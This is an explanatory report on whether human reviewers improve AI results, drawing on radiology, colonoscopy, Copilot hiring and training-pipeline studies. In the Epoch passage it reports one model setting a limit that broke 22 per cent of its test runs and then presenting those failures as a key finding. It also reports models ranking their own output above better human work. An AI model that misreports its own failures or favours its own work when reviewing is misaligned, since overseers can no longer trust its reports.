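*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people make AI's results more accurate. In the study, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each of several abnormalities. Radiologists read some cases with the X-ray alone and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both added to it. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

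On the two main abnormalities, the AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. But showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them by about 4 per cent. Giving them the clinical history brought their answers 4 per cent closer to the specialists'.

The radiologists did take the AI's estimates into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. They became more accurate when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

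Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. They describe how a radiologist combines the two opinions with the formula

*log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)*

A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. For the radiologists, the best estimates were 0.26 and 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply those odds by ten. The correct probability is 71 per cent, but a radiologist with these weights would reach only 35 per cent.

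The other mistake is treating the AI as an independent second opinion, when both opinions come from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A faint shadow makes the radiologist suspect it, and the AI then gives a probability of 30 per cent. A radiologist who makes this mistake becomes more suspicious, because 30 is well above 10. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's 30 per cent, based on the same shadow, may be a reason to be less suspicious. The researchers estimate that in 22.5 per cent of the readings, someone who made this mistake would have adjusted their own estimate in the wrong direction.

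The first mistake can make a radiologist with AI do worse than the AI alone, because the less accurate opinion gets more weight. When the AI was confident that nothing was there, its help improved the radiologists' answers, but its own answers were better still. This mistake alone would never make radiologists do worse than they would without AI, but the second mistake can.

The human opinion still had some value, since an ideal combination of human and AI readings would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists, compared with 78 per cent for the AI alone. But radiologists didn't combine the two well, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They worked out the best split for one abnormality, cloudy areas in the lungs, pricing a human reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing.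 The split with the fewest costly errors saved $4.90 a case compared with having radiologists read everything, and was more accurate. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have made a similar case for a "division of labor" in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*.

A real department would probably save much less than half its reading time, because the calculation covers one abnormality at a time and a radiologist has to open the X-ray if even one possible finding needs human review. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. Assisted reading does sometimes help. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, perhaps partly because they looked at the images before switching on the software's marks.

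Other work suggests that these radiologists are not alone in making the two mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people also gave AI advice too little weight, though they gave it more if they believed the AI was accurate. In the theoretical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the AI's capability and the overlap between its evidence and the worker's determine whether it helps the worker, harms the worker or should decide alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that AI can worsen decisions when people overlook this overlap. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did when they had the clinical history. That advantage will shrink if hospitals give the same records to the software.

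### When reviewers trust the software too much

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust the AI when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating of how suspicious the image was. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

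This doesn't contradict the finding that radiologists underweight AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI across all their cases, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the AI was wrong. Even someone who gives a good tool the right amount of trust will still accept some of its mistakes.

A 2004 trial described by Works in Progress is better evidence of over-reliance. Breast screening specialists using older detection software found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while another group reading the same films without it found 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that specialists were reassured when it marked nothing.

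A human check improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A reviewer who corrects 3 of those but overturns 4 of the 95 right answers leaves 6 errors instead of 5. First-level lawyers in Cormack and Grossman's legal case seem to have done something similar by rejecting relevant documents. As AI becomes more accurate, there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn by mistake, so reviewers must also become more accurate for their check to remain useful.

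In the lung-clot study, radiologists' disagreement with the software fell and then levelled off. When they did disagree, follow-up scans were more likely to support them if they had diagnosed a clot the software missed than if they had dismissed one it reported (Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues). If that holds elsewhere, a hospital would gain more from having people look for missed clots than from having them overrule the software's findings.

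### How much checking is worth a reviewer's while?

Reviewers may also check too little because careful checking doesn't pay them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to AI, and who then chooses how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task. For a task given to AI,

*chance of success = AI's success rate + AI's error rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate*

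In one illustration, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent, so using the AI without checking lowers quality. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors, the success rate rises to 78 per cent, better than working by hand. The worker has to catch about 38 per cent of the errors to match the success rate of working by hand.

The reviewer and the employer don't gain equally from a correct result. Suppose that correcting an error is worth $8 to the reviewer and $30 to the employer, and that a check catches half of all errors and takes effort the reviewer values at $1. If the AI is wrong 35 per cent of the time, the check is worth $1.40 to the reviewer, which is more than the effort, so the reviewer makes it. If a better AI is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the check is worth only 40 cents to the reviewer, who stops checking even though each check is still worth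 $1.50 to the employer.

Warning reviewers about automation bias would not solve this problem, because no such bias is involved. Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly, so that of two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors, one may check the AI's work and the other accept it unread. This is a theoretical result, and professional pride or habit may lead real reviewers to check anyway. But it implies that employers who install better software could be wrong to assume that people will keep checking as before.

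### Can AI make the final judgement?

AI already makes some narrow decisions without a human reviewer. TikTok's software removes videos on its own, and Vara's can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Work that needs broader judgement is harder to hand over, but AI is improving at it quickly.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning experiments and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. The two models did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding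 about the models it was testing.

A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, and that the models ranked their own output above better human work. For review, this bias is a more serious weakness than the average score, because a reviewer's main job is to tell good work from bad. It may persist as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more. The bias matters most when AI reviews AI-written code or papers, and much less when it reads mammograms, which are not AI-generated.

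Results are similarly mixed in political science research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to choose better questions. It also cites a broader analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. With progress this fast, it would be unwise to plan staffing several years ahead assuming that humans will still make the final judgement.

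Jobs may change little until a model reaches the required standard and then change suddenly. Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65 per cent of the requirements. But they dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Blame without control

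A reviewer may have too little time to find mistakes and still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims flagged by an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California's law now requires reviewers to consider a patient's clinical history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But because the law sets no minimum time, a regulator would need evidence of how the doctors worked to show a violation.

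A quick review can still be useful. In Norway the median time for reading a screening mammogram is 25 seconds, and radiologists find cancers at that speed. Speed matters less than whether the reviewer would notice a wrong result and has the authority to change it.

Employers can test whether reviewers notice the AI's errors. They can have a second person re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. iKang already checks a sample of its radiologists' work. Employers can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 69 and 91 per cent. A random sample would need to be far larger to give an equally precise estimate, because it would contain so few errors. However, the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, and the employer has to keep them from affecting any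 patient or client.

Such tests can show that reviewers are missing errors, but they don't give reviewers more time, as a workload limit does. American laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer have had such a limit for decades, since Congress responded to reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes a slide. Laboratories must also recheck at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners judge negative, and screeners take a yearly test on slides with known answers.

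Unlike a signature rule, the slide limit sets a minimum number of staff. A laboratory that has people examine 1,000 slides a day needs at least ten screeners, even if software could help each of them work faster. It could use fewer only if regulators relaxed the limit or let software clear some of the slides alone.

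## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer skilled workers, and what happens to pay?

Few employers face a staffing rule like the one for cervical smears, so most can decide how many people to hire once they have AI. The best evidence on what they decide comes from software. Large firms that adopted GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, hired fewer junior programmers over the following year, but their hiring of experienced programmers did not clearly change. Studies of whole occupations also find fewer jobs for young workers, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. There is much less evidence on pay.

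### Why comparing adopters with other firms misleads

Comparing firms that bought AI with firms that didn't can be very misleading, because the same firms over the same period can support a claim that AI destroys jobs or a claim that it creates them. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) looked at technical workers, meaning people who build, test or maintain software, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At firms that later adopted Copilot, technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent relative to other firms, but technical headcount rose by 6.7 per cent.

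Neither claim follows. The adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall when the boom ended, but they still employed most of the people they had taken on. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before firms could buy the business version of Copilot. Even at firms that never adopted it, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 per cent in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024.

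The audit study by Fedyk and colleagues has the same weakness, since the firms chose how much to invest in AI.

### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

Raymond and Dillon got round the problem by using the timing of firms' contract reviews. In a large firm, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve new software before programmers can install it, and getting them together takes effort. All 5,414 firms in the study already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and each had a scheduled date to review its contract. The firms had set those dates before Copilot for businesses went on sale in January 2023. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in November, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

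The researchers compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. Firms with early and late reviews had similar industries, staff and past hiring. The early ones were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had dealt with their biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for size barely changed the results. Reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring. Later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general budget squeeze should also have reduced. (Copilot doesn't do accounting, so this isn't evidence about how AI affects accountants.)

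A year after the review, technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower than at firms still waiting. Firms had also advertised fewer technical jobs and took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. The study detected no change in how many people left, though it can't rule out an increase of up to about 12 per cent.

### Whom does the 29 per cent describe?

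Some of the reviewed firms did not buy Copilot, and others would have bought it without a review. Reaching a review raised the share of firms with Copilot by about 19 percentage points after a year. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall in hiring must have come from those extra adopters:

*effect of Copilot = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption*

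This is a logarithmic change of −0.079 ÷ 0.193, or about −0.41, which is a fall of 34 per cent. Raymond and Dillon's main estimate, which uses quarterly data, is a fall of 29 per cent, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

The 29 per cent fall therefore applies to firms that adopted Copilot because a meeting was already scheduled, and would otherwise not have adopted it yet. It excludes firms that bought Copilot as soon as they could and firms that never bought it. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent fall across all reviewed firms is statistically significant, so it is better evidence that hiring fell at all.

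For the same reason, it is hard to say how much of the wider slump in technical hiring Copilot caused. Average hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for about 19 per cent of that decline if it affected only the firms that adopted it because of a review, and about half if it affected all adopters equally. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably caused much of the rest.

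The study detected no change in total technical headcount, but it could have missed a fall caused by reduced hiring. The average firm had 823 technical workers. If it hired 16 fewer people a quarter for a year and as many people left as before, it would end up with 64 fewer, or about 8 per cent. The review did not cause most reviewed firms to adopt AI, so the expected fall across all of them was about 2 per cent, too small for the study to detect. The estimated fall was 1.6 per cent.

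### Fewer beginners, better-qualified seniors

Hiring fell mainly among juniors whose jobs were mostly coding. At firms that a review prompted to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits went into the four roles with the most coding, and the researchers estimate that adoption cut that share to 52 per cent.

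The number of experienced software engineers hired did not clearly change, but firms became choosier. After a review, recruits to these posts were on average 1.3 years further on from their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. External hires fell by about 13 per cent, while internal appointments did not clearly change.

This is surprising, because experiments usually find that AI helps beginners most. Raymond and Dillon offer a simple formula that helps to explain it:

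*workers needed in a group = total tasks × group's share of the tasks ÷ tasks completed per worker*

Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks, juniors and seniors each do half, and every worker completes ten. The firm needs 50 of each. AI then raises every worker's output to 12.5 tasks, and seniors use it to take over 100 of the juniors' tasks. The firm now needs 32 juniors, a fall of 36 per cent, and 48 seniors, a fall of 4 per cent. AI raised output per worker equally in both groups, but the number of juniors fell more because seniors took over some of their work.

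The researchers could not observe how firms divided their tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. It is plausible because junior coding work often comes in separate pieces that are easy to specify and check. Experienced engineers also design systems and coordinate teams, and some may now spend more time checking AI-written code.

The data end in June 2025. For most of the period, Copilot answered questions in a chat window and completed code as people typed, and companies had barely begun to use agents that carry out whole programming tasks. Today's tools could therefore have a larger effect, or one that reaches more senior staff. But some firms may have cut hiring because they expected more from AI than it delivered, and their hiring could recover. The firms were large, averaging about 8,300 employees, and smaller employers may have hired some of the people these firms turned away.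 Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Studies of occupations cover far more kinds of work, but they rely on estimates of which jobs AI could affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was thus 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages did not collapse. The gap came from slower hiring, as it did at the Copilot firms.

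Two results weaken this evidence about AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean that young graduates struggled for other reasons, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates learn to do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as proof of what AI caused.

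Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), whose study Gan summarises, looked at firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of about 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9 per cent relative to other firms, because they hired more slowly, while senior employment showed no break in trend. This matches the Copilot result well. But the firms chose to adopt, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters could explain some of the fall.

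The newest figures cover all office work. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5 per cent) fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict. This estimate assumes that the trend would have continued. The researchers think firms hired fewer people rather than laying workers off, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. The researchers also list higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the shortfall.

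### Could remote work be the real cause?

Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have therefore blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Juniors need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire juniors.

Their data cover 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how much the junior share of hires fell in more exposed work, considering AI and remote work first separately and then together. The table shows the change in the junior share within firms for each standard deviation of exposure.

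| Type of exposure | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 points | −1.57 points |
| Generative AI | −1.59 points | −0.45 points |

Most of the AI effect on junior hiring disappears when remote work is taken into account, although AI and remote work each look like a good explanation when considered alone. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors than otherwise similar firms did.

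Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced, because the study measures both remote work and AI only indirectly. The criticism is fairer about AI, because Lambert and Schindler could see which firms offered remote jobs but had no equivalent record of which firms used AI. A poor measure of AI use would make AI's effect look smaller. They tested for this with simulations and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly bad to explain their result.

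Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same approach on their payroll data and got a different result. Accounting for remote work reduced the gap for young workers only from 18 points to 15, and they also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

Remote work is unlikely to explain the Copilot result, because the date of a firm's GitHub review has no obvious connection with where its staff work. AI may therefore have reduced junior hiring at firms that bought a coding assistant, though remote work may well account for a good part of the national decline.

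Lambert and Schindler also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), which linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study is a useful check on the more alarming American figures because it measures actual adoption instead of guessing which jobs are exposed. But workers' earnings and hours can stay the same while firms stop hiring newcomers, and the American studies find most of the change in that hiring.

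Gan gives another reason for caution about studies that start in 2022. White-collar occupations in which execution makes up more of the work have grown more slowly in every period he examined since 2012, with no break after 2022. The difference shrinks by about four-fifths when he compares occupations within the same broad family. Because execution-heavy occupations were already growing more slowly a decade before ChatGPT, their slow growth since then is poor evidence that generative AI is the cause or that evaluation work protects reviewers from AI.

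### Does it matter how people use the AI?

Of these studies, only the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues separates uses of AI that automate a task from uses that augment the person doing it. It used Anthropic data in which Claude had classified its own conversations with users. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10 per cent. Augmenting use had no clear effect on employment of young workers and was associated with about 2 per cent higher employment among those aged 41 to 49.

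This supports the idea that augmentation is safer for jobs, but the labels describe conversations, not how an employer organises work. The Copilot firms hired fewer juniors even though a person still decided whether to accept each suggestion, which is augmentation by the usual definition. A reviewer who is told that AI will only assist the team should probably ask who will do the tasks the team used to give to beginners.

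### What happens to pay?

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which tasks the technology removes from a job. If it removes the less expert tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise and fewer people can do it, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. Removing the expert tasks tends to lower wages and raise employment, because more people can do what is left.

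The theory predicts different outcomes for different review jobs. For an experienced lawyer, sorting documents by relevance is the less expert part of the job. If software takes it over, the lawyer still handles strategy, privilege and disputes with the other side, so the theory predicts fewer lawyers, each paid more. A contract reviewer who only sorts documents has no expert tasks left, and is more likely to lose the job than to get a rise.

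Radiology is harder to classify, because spotting a faint abnormality takes years of training. The higher basic pay at iKang fits the view that spotting abnormalities is the less expert part of the job. But if software became so good at it that people only had to confirm the findings, the software would be doing the expert part. Less qualified staff could then do the remaining work for less money, unless the law still required a radiologist. Employment would rise only if demand for readings grew enough, which is unlikely in screening.

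Average pay can mislead here because it can go up when junior staff leave, even if nobody gets a rise. Suppose a department has ten juniors on $60,000 and five seniors on $120,000, an average of $80,000. If it loses six juniors and doesn't replace them, the average increases to about $93,000, while total pay falls by 30 per cent. To test the theory, researchers need to follow the pay of the same people or of new recruits to the same kind of post.

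Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among people who stayed with the same employer, basic pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious link with exposure. These pay differences were all small compared with the change in employment. Pay may be slow to adjust, or gains in some jobs may cancel losses in others. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

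Azar and colleagues (2025), cited by Lambert and Schindler, found larger effects using résumés and job advertisements. Average wages fell by 4.5 per cent at exposed firms, and starting wages for junior posts fell by 6.3 per cent. If this is right, beginners face both fewer openings and lower pay. But the study measures exposure, so remote work could be a factor here too. Raymond and Dillon did not measure pay, and the growth in American radiologists' pay mostly reflects a general rise in doctors' earnings. Whether AI raises or lowers reviewers' pay is therefore still mostly a matter of theory.

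### Do the results apply to reviewers?

Most of these studies concern programmers or whole occupations, and results for a whole occupation can obscure differences between reviewers and everyone else in it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the occupations that suit remote work but have relatively low exposure to AI. That rating may be reasonable for lawyers in general, but a lawyer who reads documents for relevance all day is very exposed.

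The role closest to professional review in the Copilot study is probably the quality-assurance engineer, who tests software that other people have written. It was one of the four roles with the most coding, and the estimated effect on junior hiring was negative in all four. The estimates for single roles are too noisy to be strong evidence, but they don't suggest that checking other people's work protected junior workers.

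The Copilot result applies elsewhere only if juniors' work divides into tasks that AI can complete and a senior can check quickly. First-level document review and routine audit tests meet this condition. A trainee radiologist's work fits it less well, because a senior may have to check the report against the whole scan. Employers must also be free to change whom they hire. A law firm can choose to recruit fewer graduates, although large American firms have barely done so since 2022. A hospital may need approval or outside funding to change its training posts.

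Slower hiring reduces employment faster where staff turnover is high. The average Copilot firm hired the equivalent of a quarter of its technical staff each year, so a 29 per cent cut in hiring soon makes a large difference to staff numbers. Only about 2.5 per cent of American radiologists leave the workforce each year. If hospitals replaced 29 per cent fewer of them and the profession was otherwise stable, it would shrink by less than 1 per cent a year.

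Job titles can also stay the same while the work changes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, employers shifted towards advertising work that was less exposed to AI. About half of the shift came from advertising different jobs, and 39 per cent came from rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. An audit firm could therefore advertise as many junior posts as before but give the people it hires far less first-pass review.

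## If juniors do less first-pass work, who becomes a senior reviewer?

An audit firm that keeps its junior posts but gives the routine testing to software may struggle to find good partners in ten or fifteen years. The argument is that reviewers learn judgement by doing first-pass work, and AI now does much of that work, so employers hire fewer juniors or teach them less. By this argument, the shortage of seniors would appear long after the decisions that caused it, because a junior needs years to become a senior.

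The reasoning about timing is sound, but there is little direct evidence that reviewers who start their careers using AI end up with worse judgement. A shortage also depends on employers needing about as many seniors in the 2030s and 2040s as they do now, which is far from certain.

### How a hiring cut reaches the senior ranks

Gan describes the number of seniors with a simple equation:

*seniors next year = seniors now − departures + promotion rate × juniors hired L years ago*

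*L* is the number of years a junior takes to become a senior, and the promotion rate is the share of juniors who become seniors. In Gan's illustrative scenario, 3.3 per cent of seniors leave each year, which implies a senior career of about 30 years.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors and hires 100 juniors a year, of whom 33 eventually become seniors, replacing the 33 seniors who leave each year. It then cuts its intake by 30 per cent, to 70 juniors, of whom about 23 will become seniors. If juniors take ten years to become seniors, the number of seniors stays the same for a decade, because everyone promoted in that time joined before the cut. After that, more seniors leave each year than are promoted.

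| Years after the cut | Seniors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 954 |
| 20 | 914 |
| 31 | 848 |
| 50 | 778 |
| Long run | 700 |

The number of seniors eventually settles at 700, where the 3.3 per cent who leave each year equal the 23 who join. About 21 years after the lag ends, the number has fallen halfway to that level. A manager who watched only the number of seniors would see nothing wrong for ten years, and restoring the old intake at that point would take another ten years to have any effect.

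Gan tries lags of 6, 10 and 15 years. If the lag starts in 2022, the first gap would appear in about 2028, 2032 or 2037, so nobody can test the prediction yet.

Gan also describes a loss of quality. If people build evaluation skill by doing execution work, juniors who do less of it become less skilled seniors. If average skill fell by 10 per cent, 700 seniors could evaluate only as much as 630 used to. This could happen even if the profession never cut its hiring.

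Employers can respond by raising the promotion rate, which is fixed in the example. A profession that promoted 47 per cent of its juniors (33 of 70), instead of 33 per cent, would keep all 1,000 seniors. That seems feasible at a large law firm, where many associates leave before they could become partners. It would be harder in radiology, where most trainees probably qualify already.

### Why a firm may train too few people

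The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for skills that an employee can take to a rival. Professional firms addressed this problem by selling juniors' work while the juniors learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent post by the economist Luis Garicano.

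Suppose a junior costs a firm $120,000 a year in pay and supervision and does work worth $130,000. The firm comes out ahead even if the junior leaves as soon as the training ends. If AI reduces the value of that work to $70,000, five years of training cost the firm a net $250,000. It can recover the money only if the junior stays and accepts less than a rival would pay.

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) models training as an exchange in which juniors, who can't afford to pay cash, work for less than their work is worth. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI affects this exchange in two opposite ways. It makes basic work nearly free, so juniors have less to offer in return for training. But it also makes fully trained people more productive, so juniors have more to learn and firms have more to gain from advanced trainees.

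In the model, training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if a trained person using AI produces more than *e* times (about 2.72 times) what AI produces alone. If AI alone does work worth $100,000 a year, the threshold for a trained reviewer using AI is about $272,000. Below that level, training may still pay, but further advances in AI could lead firms to stop training altogether.

The number *e* also appears in *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), an earlier paper whose model has no AI. In that model, the firm does best if it first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of a trained person's output. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge by working. A novice who started with less would work cheaply for longer but produce less along the way. If AI alone can produce less than 37 per cent of what a trained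 person produces with it, the firm can start novices at the usual point. If AI can produce more, novices have to start at a higher level, which leaves the firm less knowledge to exchange for cheap work.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models a firm and a junior who go ahead with training whenever it benefits them jointly. It argues that juniors can still learn too little, because each firm's entry-level tasks train people for the whole industry. A firm that automates those tasks barely changes the industry's supply of experienced people, so it ignores the effect, but the supply shrinks a lot if every firm does the same. A junior can't prevent this by accepting lower pay, because the firm's decision affects many workers at once.

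Where people learn a great deal on the job, Afrouzi and colleagues' model has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, managers use cheap AI to create new tasks, and juniors learn from those tasks and become managers who create more. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that learning dwindles or stops. To prevent this, they propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax on all uses of AI could backfire by discouraging new tasks too. The model can't predict which outcome any particular profession is heading for.

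Juniors could also learn less even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers what happens if the best experts replace some of their juniors with software. Those juniors then work for weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less. The opposite happens if AI frees enough of the best experts' time for them to supervise more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but no study has yet tracked which seniors the displaced juniors go on to work for.

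### Do beginners learn less with AI?

Gan and Afrouzi's group assume that juniors learn by doing the work themselves, while in the other models juniors learn from the experts they work for. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who randomly assigned people to use AI and found that it reduced the skills they acquired. This directly supports the idea that people learn by doing, though a short experiment can't show what happens to judgement over a decade.

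The closest evidence on medical trainees comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can become cancer. This resembles reading scans, except that the doctor also has to handle the instrument. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without AI, then with an image detector (not a generative model) that marks possible polyps on the live video, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies.

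| Examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors find polyps while it was on. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the average gives more weight to the other four. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times the original odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

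Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. But trainees should normally improve, and the inexperienced group's first and last phases were on average 17 months apart. The lack of improvement could mean that AI slowed their learning, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no comparison group that trained without AI.

In law, the argument rests mostly on professional opinion. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*) that junior work has always both earned fees and trained lawyers, and that automation leaves juniors little to train on. Slaw's *The hidden economics of the vanishing apprenticeship* (2026) asks who will verify AI's output if new lawyers have never done the underlying work. It also admits that calling the old system an apprenticeship makes it sound better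 than it was, because supervision was often inconsistent. Well before generative AI, large firms had given much of their first-level document review to temporary staff, so many of today's younger partners probably learned their judgement from other work.

### Can experienced reviewers lose their skill?

AI might also weaken judgement that people have already developed. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study. Four centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study included only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

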